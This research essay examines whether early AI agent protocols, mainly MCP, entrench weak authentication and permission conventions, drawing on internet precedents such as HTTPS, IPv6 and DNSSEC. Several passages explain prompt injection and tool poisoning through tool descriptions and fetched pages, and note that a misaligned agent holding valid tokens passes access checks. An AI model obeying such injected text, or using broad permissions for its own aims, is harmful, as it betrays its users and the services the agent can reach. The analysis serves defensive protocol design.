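# Lock-in of early AI agent protocols: authentication, permissions and the difficulty of later change

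## Agent protocols, the case for early release and the entrenchment objection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or changing a file. The model only produces text, so other software has to read it, run the requested operation and return the result. An agent protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules for this exchange, and it can connect an agent to tools, data or other agents. The most widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find each other and delegate tasks.

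Without a shared protocol, a developer who wants an assistant to read both a company's calendar and its customer records has to write a connector for each, and a developer with a different assistant has to write both again. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as a way to avoid this duplication. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, fifteen months after the launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. MCP's rules on who may connect and what they may do were still being developed as it spread, and the first specification did not require authentication. The debate over when to release AI agents depends partly on whether developers can still change these early conventions now that so much software relies on them.

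### How an agent calls a tool

In MCP, the host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. The host runs a separate client to handle the connection to each server, so an editor that uses one server for a folder of files and another for an error-tracking service runs two clients.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a question about the weather as its example. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. One entry is `weather_current`, which needs a location and optionally takes units. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model. When the user asks about San Francisco, the model requests `weather_current`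 with that location, and the client sends the request on as a `tools/call` message. The server looks up the weather and returns text saying it is 68°F and partly cloudy, with light winds from the west. The host passes this to the model, which writes the answer.

A model reads everything the server returns as text, including the descriptions of the server's tools. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. A malicious server can put such text in its tool descriptions, and a legitimate server can pass it on by accident when it fetches a web page that someone has tampered with.

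According to the Model Context Protocol design principles, servers should be "extremely easy to build", and the host takes on the harder work of enforcing consent and security policy. This probably helps explain why there are so many servers, but it also lets people publish one without knowing much about security. Most server developers use a software development kit (SDK), a code library that implements the protocol, instead of writing protocol messages by hand, so they inherit the SDK's defaults.

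The Model Context Protocol (MCP) runs in two modes. In the local mode, which uses the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. This mode came first in practice. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described on launch day how the Claude Desktop app ran local servers this way. In the remote mode, which uses Streamable HTTP, the server runs elsewhere on the internet and typically serves many clients. The two modes have different security problems. A local server usually runs with the user's own access to the machine, so the main concern is whether the program is safe to start. A remote server receives requests from strangers and must determine which to accept.

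### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and authorization decides what that caller may do. A service can get one right and the other wrong, for example by carefully checking each user's identity but then letting every user delete every file.

OAuth is the web's standard tool for letting one program act on a person's account in another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the body that maintains most internet standards, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. If the customer handed over their password, the printing service could do anything the customer can, and a break-in there would expose the whole account. The IETF also points out that the customer could only cut the service off by changing the password, which would cut off every other service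 using it. With OAuth, the customer instead logs in at a separate authorization server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service an access token, a credential with a limited scope and lifetime.

In MCP, the client takes the place of the printing service and the MCP server takes the place of the photo site. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP* describes the login. A client that calls a protected server without a token gets back a "401 Unauthorized" error with the address of a file that names the authorization server to use. The client looks up that server's addresses and establishes an identity there, a step whose rules have since changed. It then opens a browser window, where the user logs in and approves the permissions. The client receives a code through the browser, exchanges it for a token, and attaches the token to every request from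 then on. In the guide's example, the token lasts an hour.

The MCP server still has to check the tokens it receives. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now houses MCP, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer, who can turn away someone with a genuine passport. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), require a server to reject any token issued for a different server, so a thief can't steal a token from a poorly secured service and use it at a more valuable one. Tokens also carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If an agent with only that scope tries to write a file, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, `files:write`, and the client can then ask the user for it.

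Authorization remains optional in MCP, so its authorization rules apply only where someone has enabled them. The documentation strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data such as email. Local servers mostly don't use it and instead take their credentials from the environment (settings already stored on the machine).

### Why release agents while they are weak

In October 2024, a month before it released MCP, Anthropic opened a public beta in which its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet operated a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of the same kind and generally 70–75% for people.

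Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing computer use anyway. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The new model was at Level 2, which required nothing beyond the measures Anthropic already had. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic therefore judged that "it's likely better to introduce computer use now", and start work on the safety problems before the stakes were too high, than to wait and introduce it in a much more dangerous model.

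The reasoning assumes that capable models will get access to computers sooner or later, that some problems appear only in use, or at least appear much faster there, and that a failure does less harm when the agent is weak. The last assumption seems hard to dispute, at least for immediate harm. Anthropic's own post gave an early example of a problem to work on, which is that a model reading screenshots from the internet may also read a prompt injection.

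Anthropic made this argument about a skill of its model. The following month, it gave MCP the more ordinary purpose of producing better and more relevant responses. But the argument also applies fairly well to protocols. If agents are going to need shared ways of reaching tools, it's better to find the flaws in them while the agents that use them can't do much.

### The entrenchment objection

The entrenchment objection to releasing weak agents early is that people will build things around them that are hard to change later. One can accept that weak agents do less damage and still raise this objection. A company can replace its model with a safer one, but it can't replace a protocol on its own, because the programs that use the protocol belong to thousands of different owners. Conventions that were good enough for agents that fail at most tasks may therefore still be in force when agents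 succeed at most of them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the entrenchment objection for protocols, in a short passage on lock-in. The paper covers the technical systems and shared rules outside an agent that shape its effects on the world, and it warns that wide adoption of insecure or otherwise harmful infrastructure could be hard to reverse. A party that leaves a common protocol may lose important traffic because others still use it, and the benefit of leaving may arrive only once enough others have left too. The paper's example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce routes for internet traffic. Any network can announce a route it doesn't have, but a verifiable version of the protocol has spread slowly.

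Lock-in here means that a worse convention persists after a better one is available, because users who depend on each other find it hard to switch. The passage recommends adopting procedures for updating the infrastructure effectively, and doesn't conclude that developers should hold agents back. This recommendation suggests that Chan and colleagues think the problem is manageable if someone prepares for it.

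Bucknall and colleagues apply the same worry to MCP and sort the barriers into practical and economic ones. The practical barriers are that new security features take work to implement, may slow a system down, and have to be added without interrupting service. Operators also often keep the old version running to support older programs, which attackers can exploit. The economic barrier is that each operator may gain almost nothing from a secure protocol until the others adopt it, even where the cost is modest. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a lasting security deficit are present in MCP, but say they have not shown that such a deficit exists.

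The objection also applies more strongly to some features of an agent system than to others. A protocol for communication between agents is useless unless both agents support it. But Chan and colleagues note that an oversight layer, which lets a person inspect and stop an agent's actions, helps the first user who installs it. A mechanism for undoing those actions does too. In MCP, for example, one host can add a confirmation dialog without consulting anyone. Changing how clients identify themselves to servers requires cooperation from both sides, so lock-in should appear there if it occurs at all.

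### The reply from early use

Defenders of early release can answer that use also reveals a protocol's flaws, and that there is little to migrate early on. If a protocol is released only once agents are strong, people will discover its flaws later, when it is under heavier use.

The history of the internet offers some support for early release. Bucknall and colleagues contrast TCP/IP, the protocols that won, with their 1980s rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The group behind TCP/IP required working implementations alongside its proposals and revised the specifications as people used them. The OSI project aimed for complete formal standards before implementations existed. Governments and major vendors backed it, but its specifications were so complex that making two implementations work together was difficult. By the early 1990s, many of its committees were coordinating by email over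 TCP/IP. Designing everything in advance is therefore a real alternative to early release, but it has a poor record. However, TCP/IP won without having solved its security problems, so this history supports early use as a way to get a working protocol but leaves open whether that protocol will be safe.

David Soria Parra, co-inventor of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), made a similar claim about the protocol's major revision of July 2026, which breaks older programs. He attributed the revision to lessons from the previous 18 months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Delaying MCP's release would also have left developers connecting assistants to data with custom code, as they were already doing. Without a common specification, a flaw repeated across thousands of private connectors would have to be fixed in each one.

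The reply works only if protocols are repaired faster than their use grows, and use has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year, and the maintainers put them at close to half a billion. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Still, the installed base (the deployed programs that depend on a given version) could count as small only for a short period. The reply therefore depends largely on how quickly a protocol becomes harder to change as it gains users.

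### A worked example of adoption

Suppose a server has 100 clients, each worth 1 to its operator, and each client uses only one version of the protocol. Let *m* be the number of clients that use the new version.

If the server stays with the old version, it serves 100 − *m* clients. If it switches outright, it serves *m* clients and brings a security gain of 4, but the operator pays 20 to rework, at short notice, everything that relied on the old version. Switching pays when

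*m* + 4 − 20 > 100 − *m*,

that is, when *m* is above 58. At 50 the operator stays put, even though half the clients have already moved. The authors of the remaining clients, looking at a server that speaks only the old version, have every reason to stay put as well. Nobody in this story is careless. Each party would be content to move if the others went first.

The usual way around this is a compatibility mode, in which the server supports both versions. Suppose the burden on the operator is 5, because an SDK handles most of the change and ordinary maintenance can cover the rest. The server then keeps all 100 clients, and adding the new version is worthwhile once *m* is above 5. But security doesn't improve, because an attacker can use the old version for as long as the server supports it.

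The operator must drop the old version to get the gain. It has already spent the 5 and done the maintenance, so neither affects the choice. Keeping both versions is worth 100 and dropping the old one is worth *m* + 4, so dropping it is better only when *m* is above 96. Compatibility mode made the change far easier to begin, but finishing it is now much harder than an outright switch would have been.

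With *n* clients and a security gain of *s*, the operator drops the old version once *m* exceeds *n* − *s*, which is when fewer than *s* clients would be cut off. For a gain of 4, that means more than 6 clients out of 10, 96 out of 100, or 996 out of 1,000. This rising share is the strongest point in favour of fixing things early, but it assumes that the gain stays the same as the server grows. If a break-in would expose more people on a larger server, and the operator cares about that, *s* grows too and the required share need not rise.

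The threshold of 96 also depends on the assumptions. If supporting two versions has a continuing cost of 5, dropping one saves that money and lowers the threshold to 91. If a regulator or a large customer raised the operator's security gain to 40, the threshold would instead fall to 60. The calculation includes only the operator's own gain, so when a break-in mostly hurts users or other services that the agent can reach, the operator may keep the old path open long after closing it would be better for everyone combined.

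### What counts as change, and why flaws persist

The example makes it plain that "MCP has fixed this" can refer to quite different situations. Four levels of change need separate treatment.

| Level | What has happened | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The published text contains the new rule | The protocol's maintainers |
| SDKs | The standard code libraries implement it, ideally by default | Library developers |
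| Deployed systems | Running hosts, clients and servers use it | Thousands of separate operators |
| Retirement | Running systems refuse the old path | The same operators, at the expense of anyone who still relies on it |

The July 2026 revision shows how far apart these levels can be. The Model Context Protocol maintainers published the new text and updated their SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# on the same day, so the first two levels changed together. They also adopted a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Even then, removing it from the text won't by itself switch off any running servers, and most of the security benefit comes at the last two levels. MCP may therefore be very easy to change when measured by revisions of the specification, but hard to change when measured by how many old servers still answer requests.

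A flaw can survive at the third or fourth level for reasons other than lock-in. One is that there may be no known fix. Bucknall and colleagues point out that many problems in agent security have no robust technical solution yet. Tool poisoning, for instance, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions, works because language models are susceptible to it. A new protocol would have the same problem, so early adoption can't be the cause. A flaw may also survive through neglect, when a single operator could apply an existing fix without disturbing any client but hasn't done so.

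Newly built servers help to distinguish lock-in from neglect. A new server has no existing clients to lose, so if it lacks a protection that current SDKs offer and current clients support, neglect is the better explanation. If old servers lack the protection and new ones have it, lock-in becomes more plausible, though neglect of old servers would produce much the same pattern. Lock-in should also affect how operators behave. For example, they may keep supporting both the old and new versions because particular clients still need the old one. Lock-in and neglect can also occur together. SDK developers may keep an unsafe default because changing it would break existing programs, and an operator who never looks at the settings then inherits it. This combines lock-in among the SDK developers with neglect by the operator, but a survey of deployed servers would show only the unsafe setting.

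### Attackers outside, agents inside

Most of OAuth's machinery is designed to keep unauthorized people out. Restraining an agent that already has access is a different problem. If an agent holds a valid token to read and send a user's email, a stranger without the token is blocked, but the agent passes every check even if it is misaligned and pursues aims its user doesn't share. Prompt injection falls between these cases because the attacker is an outsider who acts through an agent with valid credentials. Bucknall and colleagues write that authentication and authorization are essential for MCP but unlikely to be sufficient.

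Narrow scopes help against both dangers because they limit what anyone holding the token can do. Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers and rollbacks (ways to undo an agent's actions) most useful against misuse and misalignment. Identifying the agent, or the person behind it, instead makes it easier to hold someone to account afterwards.

Early deployment can reveal a great deal about badly protected servers, because human attackers were already skilled in 2024 and such a server is a good target for them even when the agent using it is weak. It reveals much less about the danger of giving excessive permissions to a capable agent with aims of its own. An agent that fails at most of what it tries won't do much with a token that is broader than it needs, so the habit of granting broad tokens can spread for years without giving anyone a reason to change it.

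## How the internet's early protocols took security added later

The prediction that agent protocols will become hard to change rests largely on what happened to the internet. Its basic protocols grew out of a small academic network whose users mostly trusted each other, and engineers have been adding security to them since the late 1980s. Bucknall and colleagues treat this slow repair as a warning for MCP. But the same network replaced its core protocol outright in 1983, and comparing that change with the slower ones gives a better idea of when protocols become hard to change.

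### The cutover of 1983

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, began operating in 1969. Its first protocol for communication between computers, the Network Control Program (NCP), assumed a single uniform network. In the early 1970s the department was also building radio and satellite networks that NCP couldn't handle, so researchers developed TCP/IP to connect them all.

*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch from NCP to TCP/IP. Each organization on the network had to begin work on its own TCP/IP software by the start of 1982. During that year, a few relay computers would run both protocols. A user would move a file between an NCP-only computer and a TCP-only one by copying it to a relay and then to its destination.

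Postel worried that the relays might be overloaded, and measured their load as the number of NCP-only computers times the number of TCP-only ones. Computers that ran both protocols needed no relay. In what he called a "rather speculative" estimate, the network would start 1982 with 178 NCP-only computers, 2 TCP-only ones and 20 that ran both, for a load of 356. The load would peak in September at 3,825 (85 × 45) and reach zero by the end of the year. If the first 200 computers had been half NCP-only and half TCP-only, the load would have been 10,000 (100 × 100). The plan therefore depended on a compatibility mode with a fixed end date. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET permanently disabled NCP.

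This was possible partly because the network was small. Postel expected only about 250 computers on it by then. The Defense Department funded the network, had adopted TCP/IP as its standard and could turn off the old protocol for everyone, so no organization had to fear that the others would stay behind. The new protocol also gave each organization access to more networks. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a document from the Internet Architecture Board, calls an immediate replacement of this kind a "flag day" and considers it impractical or even impossible with a large number of parties. Large groups have to run both versions for a while, and the old one may spread further during that time.

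The TCP/IP protocols adopted in the cutover had no way to verify a packet's stated source, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. Many academics saw security measures as an obstacle to the free flow of information. That view became harder to hold in November 1988, when a self-replicating program written by the graduate student Robert Morris disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The next year, the security researcher Steven Bellovin published a paper on serious flaws in TCP/IP.

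The internet had about 60,000 computers by then, roughly 240 times as many as Postel had planned for. It had been easiest to change when hardly anyone was attacking it, which counts against the argument that early use reveals flaws while they are still easy to fix.

### HTTPS, from standard to default

Browsers fetch web pages using a protocol called HTTP. Version 1.0, published in 1996, had no encryption, so anyone on the path between browser and website could read or alter a page. HTTPS, which the IETF standardised in 2000, sends the same messages over an encrypted connection. It uses a technology that the browser company Netscape had developed and the IETF adopted. To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file from a recognised certificate authority that lets the browser confirm it has reached the right site.

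For years, mainly payment sites used HTTPS, because card industry rules required it. Site owners had to buy a certificate and install it, and installation was difficult even for experts. When other sites went without HTTPS, their visitors bore most of the risk. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the delay in encrypting the web to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

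In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues examined how far HTTPS had spread by February 2017. They counted a site as using HTTPS by default if it redirected visitors who arrived over HTTP. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, 54% offered HTTPS and 44% used it by default, up from 24% a year earlier. Among roughly a million sites, 40% offered it but only 10% used it by default.

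Most desktop browsing was already encrypted, which Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) attribute to a minority of popular sites. HTTPS adoption was therefore high by share of browsing but low by share of sites. Measurements of MCP could diverge in the same way if a few large servers handle most of the requests.

Several things helped HTTPS spread. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically, had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that had added HTTPS support. They attribute the growth among large sites to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox also began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP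 pages.

The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a government technology office, reported that the share of executive-branch .gov domains supporting HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority after the policy came out, and that the government had overtaken the private sector.

It's hard to say how much each of these contributed, because they overlapped. The password warnings had only just appeared by February 2017, so they can explain little of the growth up to then, though some site owners may have acted in anticipation. The federal mandate allows the clearest before-and-after comparison, but it applied directly only to government sites.

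Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, after which growth largely stopped. Most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private sites, such as pages on a company's internal network. Certificates for these sites are hard to get because different networks reuse the same names and addresses.

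### Why HTTP is still running

A website that redirects visitors to HTTPS still answers their first request over HTTP, and an attacker can intercept that request. The site can tell browsers to use HTTPS on all later visits, but only 3% of the million sites that Felt and colleagues tested did so in February 2017. Chrome's "Not Secure" label didn't solve the problem either, because it appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, and never appeared on a brief redirect.

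In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the browser now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. The default warning covers public sites, and Chrome doesn't repeat it for sites a user visits regularly. Chrome had offered the setting as an option since 2022. According to Thompson, Acer and colleagues, high adoption of HTTPS made stronger measures possible. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, whereas the same warning in 2015 would have interrupted people constantly.

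This resembles the adoption example, in which an operator can drop the old version only when very few clients still need it. Chrome has not dropped HTTP, since users can click through the warning, and the protocol still works 26 years after the IETF standardised its secure replacement.

The slow adoption of HTTPS before that point looks less like lock-in. In April 2016, only 5% of the million sites used HTTPS by default, though many of them must have opened long after 2000. A new site had no existing visitors to lose, and browsers already supported HTTPS, so cost and neglect are better explanations. Thompson, Acer and colleagues say that for many organizations behind the remaining HTTP traffic, the switch "simply has not received attention". Some sites did depend on others. Browsers stop an HTTPS page from loading scripts over HTTP, so a site whose advertising supplier used only HTTP might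 have to wait. But the clearest lock-in came at the end, when browser makers couldn't refuse HTTP without cutting people off from sites they used.

A browser maker can sometimes retire an old convention much faster. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, Google said it plans to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key in Chrome on 15 March 2027. Websites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new certificates, or visitors will see a full-page warning. Google had already contacted every authority with affected keys. The deadline is little more than three months after the announcement, which is feasible partly because websites can get replacements from a limited number of authorities. It is not yet known whether Google will keep to the date.

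### IPv6, DNSSEC and route-origin checks

In the other precedents, adopters depend more on one another. The adoption figures below come from Bucknall and colleagues, except the HTTPS figure, which comes from Chrome. The figures measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Standardised | Adoption | What a lone adopter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95–99% of page visits in Chrome | Protection for its own visitors |
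| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | Little, while everyone else has IPv4 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Single-digit percentage | Little, unless others check its signatures |
| Route-origin checks | 2012 | About 50% coverage | Little, unless other networks check too |

IPv6 is the successor to IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that the ARPANET adopted in 1983. Its main purpose is to provide more addresses, so it shows how hard a protocol is to change rather than how hard it is to secure. The two versions aren't compatible, so the original plan was for computers to run both until everyone had IPv6 and IPv4 could be retired.

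Thaler explains why IPv6 adoption took so long. Websites and internet providers gained almost nothing from it, since everyone they wanted to reach already had IPv4. Engineers also reduced the pressure to move by stretching the supply of old addresses, for instance by letting many devices share one. Deployment did not rise significantly until a few years after several regions had run out of IPv4 addresses.

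Governments tried to speed up IPv6 adoption. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but Thaler judges that few of these measures did much. Mandates therefore aren't dependable, even though one worked well for federal websites. Thaler thinks coordinated events were more successful. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies turned on IPv6 together, which reduced the risk that any one of them would lose customers if something broke. They had agreed to turn it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on.

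The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numeric address. The original system gives a computer no way to check that an answer is genuine, so a forged answer can send the computer to an attacker's machine. DNSSEC adds cryptographic signatures to DNS so that software can check the answers. A domain owner's signature protects only users whose software checks it, and checking is worthwhile only if enough domains have signatures. Each side can reasonably wait for the other, and adoption is still below 10 percent after 21 years.

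Route-origin checks address part of the weakness in the Border Gateway Protocol that Chan and colleagues use as their example of lock-in. Under Resource Public Key Infrastructure, the holder of a block of internet addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce routes to it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record, but the holder relies on them to do so. The check also covers only the origin of a route, so a malicious network can still falsely claim to be on the path to the right destination.

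### Practical and economic obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between practical obstacles (the work of adopting a secure protocol) and economic ones (too little to gain from it), which helps explain these differences. HTTPS faced both, since certificates were difficult to install and visitors bore most of the risk. DNSSEC would still face the economic obstacle even if signing a domain took one click.

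Let's Encrypt reduced the work and cost of HTTPS, while browser warnings gave site owners a reason to care about it. Adding security late also creates an economic obstacle, because people used to a cheap insecure protocol may refuse to pay for a secure one, even if they would have paid the same price had it been the only choice.

Changing a default can sometimes overcome both obstacles. Thaler's example is Explicit Congestion Notification, a 2001 standard that lets network equipment signal congestion before it starts losing data. Early attempts to use it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started accepting it by default when another computer requested it, which carried little risk. Support among the top million web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Most of their operators probably never made a decision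 about it. This matters for MCP because most developers who use it inherit the defaults of an SDK.

An earlier Internet Architecture Board document, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), lists meeting a real need and being deployable one step at a time among the basic conditions for success. It lists adequate protection against threats only among the conditions for "wild" success, when a protocol far outgrows its original purpose. A protocol can therefore become popular with weak security and run into trouble only later. Thaler adds that a transition is easiest when the parties who bear the burden also benefit, and each can do so without waiting for others.

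Thaler also recommends that designers plan for a protocol's replacement from the start. A version number in the messages isn't enough. Many HTTP programs ignored or misread the version number because it had so rarely changed. The developers of HTTP/2 therefore tested their method of agreeing on a version by deploying several drafts before the standard was finished.

They also tightened security in the new version and considered removing unencrypted connections altogether. They kept the option because they thought removing it might endanger adoption, but Thaler reports that hardly anyone deployed it. Practice was therefore stricter than the specification, while the usual worry about MCP is that practice will be laxer.

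### How far the analogy reaches

Like the internet's protocols, agent protocols become more useful as more people adopt them, and this is the shared feature that matters most for lock-in. The two also differ in several ways, not all of which make change harder.

Public research funding paid for the internet's early protocols, whereas companies developed MCP and A2A and may see them as commercial assets. A company has reason to release a protocol quickly and to avoid changes that break its customers' software. But commercial ownership can also help security spread, as Chrome's role in the adoption of HTTPS shows. It's hard to say which effect will be stronger.

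Agent protocols have also spread much faster. The internet had been in use for many years before its first major attack, the Morris worm, and was then close to the size that MCP reached in fifteen months. Its engineers made little use of those years. MCP's developers have had far less time, but they started with decades of security research that the ARPANET's designers lacked. They could also build on the security already added to the internet's protocols, since a remote MCP server can use HTTPS and OAuth from its first day.

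Bucknall and colleagues note that developers frequently update the models underlying agents, so an agent's weaknesses can shift within months and its security can improve without any change to the protocol. Such updates could help considerably with prompt injection, but a new model won't add authentication to a server whose author has stopped maintaining it. Similarly, web browsers updated regularly while a long tail of websites stayed on HTTP.

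Frequent updates are also less likely for agents built into machines. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, observe that AI software changes within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in service for years or decades. They compare this with the Internet of Things, the billions of connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, many of which shipped with fixed passwords and software that nobody could update. The Mirai botnet took over large numbers of these devices and used them for attacks. If long-lived machines come to depend on today's agent protocols, old versions could last much longer than they would in a coding assistant. This is a forecast, however, and MCP is currently used mostly in software.

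Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the internet's difficulties should count as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. The speed of adoption supports this conclusion, but it seems too strong given that agent protocols are updated frequently and security tools are already available. IPv6 and routing security require changes by thousands of independent network operators, whereas MCP runs as ordinary software on top of the web. HTTPS is probably the closer comparison, and much of the delay in its adoption came from cost and neglect.

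These cases are also a weak basis for prediction. Bucknall and colleagues wanted to understand why security is hard to add late, so they looked at protocols where it had been added late. Such cases can show how lock-in works, but not how often it happens. Calculating a base rate would require a list of all significant changes proposed to widely used protocols, including those that succeeded quickly and those that were never adopted. Some changes did go smoothly. Thaler says that HTTP/1.0 replaced the first version of HTTP mostly because the web still had few users and developers.

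A change that eventually succeeds can still take too long. HTTPS took about twenty years to become nearly universal in Chrome. A fix that slow would help little if agents became far more capable within a few years.

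## Authorization in the Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2026

MCP's written rules for remote servers have changed much faster than HTTPS spread. The maintainers published the first version of the specification in November 2024, and each of the four revisions since, the latest in July 2026, has changed how clients prove they are allowed to use a server.

### From no rules to OAuth

The first version of the protocol left out authentication and authorization, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) describes as "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. This mattered little at first because users mostly ran servers on their own machines, as AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes.

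Anyone who wanted to share a server over the internet had to improvise a way to control access. In *Authentication*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, someone who was apparently a maintainer replied early on that the team had thought about the problem but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". Another user, who wanted to protect a team's server, concluded that the only option for the time being was a proxy, a separate program that checks callers before they reach the server. The user posted one that used Google Cloud's login system about four hours after thinking of it.

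On 8 January 2025, dsp-ant (2025), a member of the MCP project, proposed adopting OAuth and making authentication "optional but standardized". The proposal entered the draft specification three weeks later, and the maintainers published the finished framework on 26 March.

The March framework allowed the authorization server to run separately from the MCP server, but it told clients to look for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's own web address. A week later, Parecki (2025) pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that this forced the MCP server to act as the authorization server too, so someone who had written a small tool would also have to issue credentials. PayPal, which already had an OAuth system, dealt with this by giving its MCP server a second login address that immediately redirected users to the real one.

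A reviewer of the original proposal had already given the maintainers this advice in January, recommending that they treat the MCP server purely as a service that accepts tokens.

### Tokens tied to one server

The June 2025 revision adopted that model. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), an MCP server checks tokens but does not issue them, and it publishes a small metadata file that names the authorization server that does. The file's format became an internet standard in April 2025, a month after the first framework came out, which partly excuses the earlier design.

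The same revision dealt with malicious servers that collect tokens. Such a server can name a reputable company's authorization server as its own. A user who connects an assistant to the malicious server then logs in on the company's genuine page, and the assistant hands the resulting token to the malicious server, which can use it at the company's server.

The June rules require the client to give the address of the MCP server it wants the token for, in a field called `resource`. The authorization server can then write that address into the token, and every MCP server has to reject tokens meant for another. The malicious server in the example would receive a token that works only there. The rules also forbid an MCP server to pass a client's token on to services behind it, so it has to get a separate token for each.

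Clients must send the `resource` field even to authorization servers that ignore it. This lets the protection spread one authorization server at a time without breaking any logins, the kind of gradual deployment the Internet Architecture Board recommends. Until an authorization server supports the field, the operator of an MCP server that relies on that authorization server must find another way to check whom a token was meant for, or break the rule requiring that check.

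The change in how clients find the authorization server seems to have gone further in practice. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, Claude finds the authorization server through the new metadata file, and the connection fails if that file is missing. A server that follows only the March 2025 rules therefore probably can't log Claude's users in.

### Why MCP chose Dynamic Client Registration

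An authorization server must identify the program requesting access so it can show the user the program's name and send the result to the right place. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an app by hand with a service such as Google and receives a client ID. This works when many apps use one large service. In MCP, the user decides which client to connect to which server, and their developers may never have heard of each other. Parecki compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird program with every mail server.

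The March 2025 framework recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), an existing OAuth standard. A client sends its name and return address to a public registration endpoint on the authorization server and immediately receives an ID. The specification called DCR "crucial" because clients can't know all servers in advance and manual registration would deter users.

In *Authentication with OAuth Indieauth to simplify registration*, an early discussion on GitHub, a contributor suggested an alternative to DCR in which each client would use a web address as its ID. The social network Bluesky already did something similar, and Parecki wrote in April 2025 that it would be "a perfectly viable approach" for MCP. But its specification was still a draft, which the IETF's OAuth group didn't adopt until October. DCR seemed the more cautious choice because it was a finished standard.

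Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) was less well tested than its status suggests. The engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said that "practically nobody" had implemented it before MCP.

### Why Client ID Metadata Documents replaced it

By August 2025, the Model Context Protocol maintainers had collected many complaints about Dynamic Client Registration. Every new connection could add an entry to the authorization server's database, so one person using Claude Desktop on two computers would create two entries. An administrator might see thousands of entries for the same program. Because anyone can write to the registration endpoint, an attacker can flood it. Operators could delete old entries, but they had no safe way to tell a client that its ID had stopped working, so the user might be unable to log in again.

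Parecki (2025) noted in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* that many clients avoided keeping track of their IDs by registering again at every login, which made the databases grow even faster. The social network Mastodon had the same problems with DCR years earlier.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed the web-address method as the new default. A Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD) is a file that the client's developer publishes at an HTTPS address, and this address serves as the client's ID. The file gives the client's name and return addresses. An authorization server reads the file when needed, so it doesn't have to store registrations. The server can also decide which clients to accept based on who owns the web domain.

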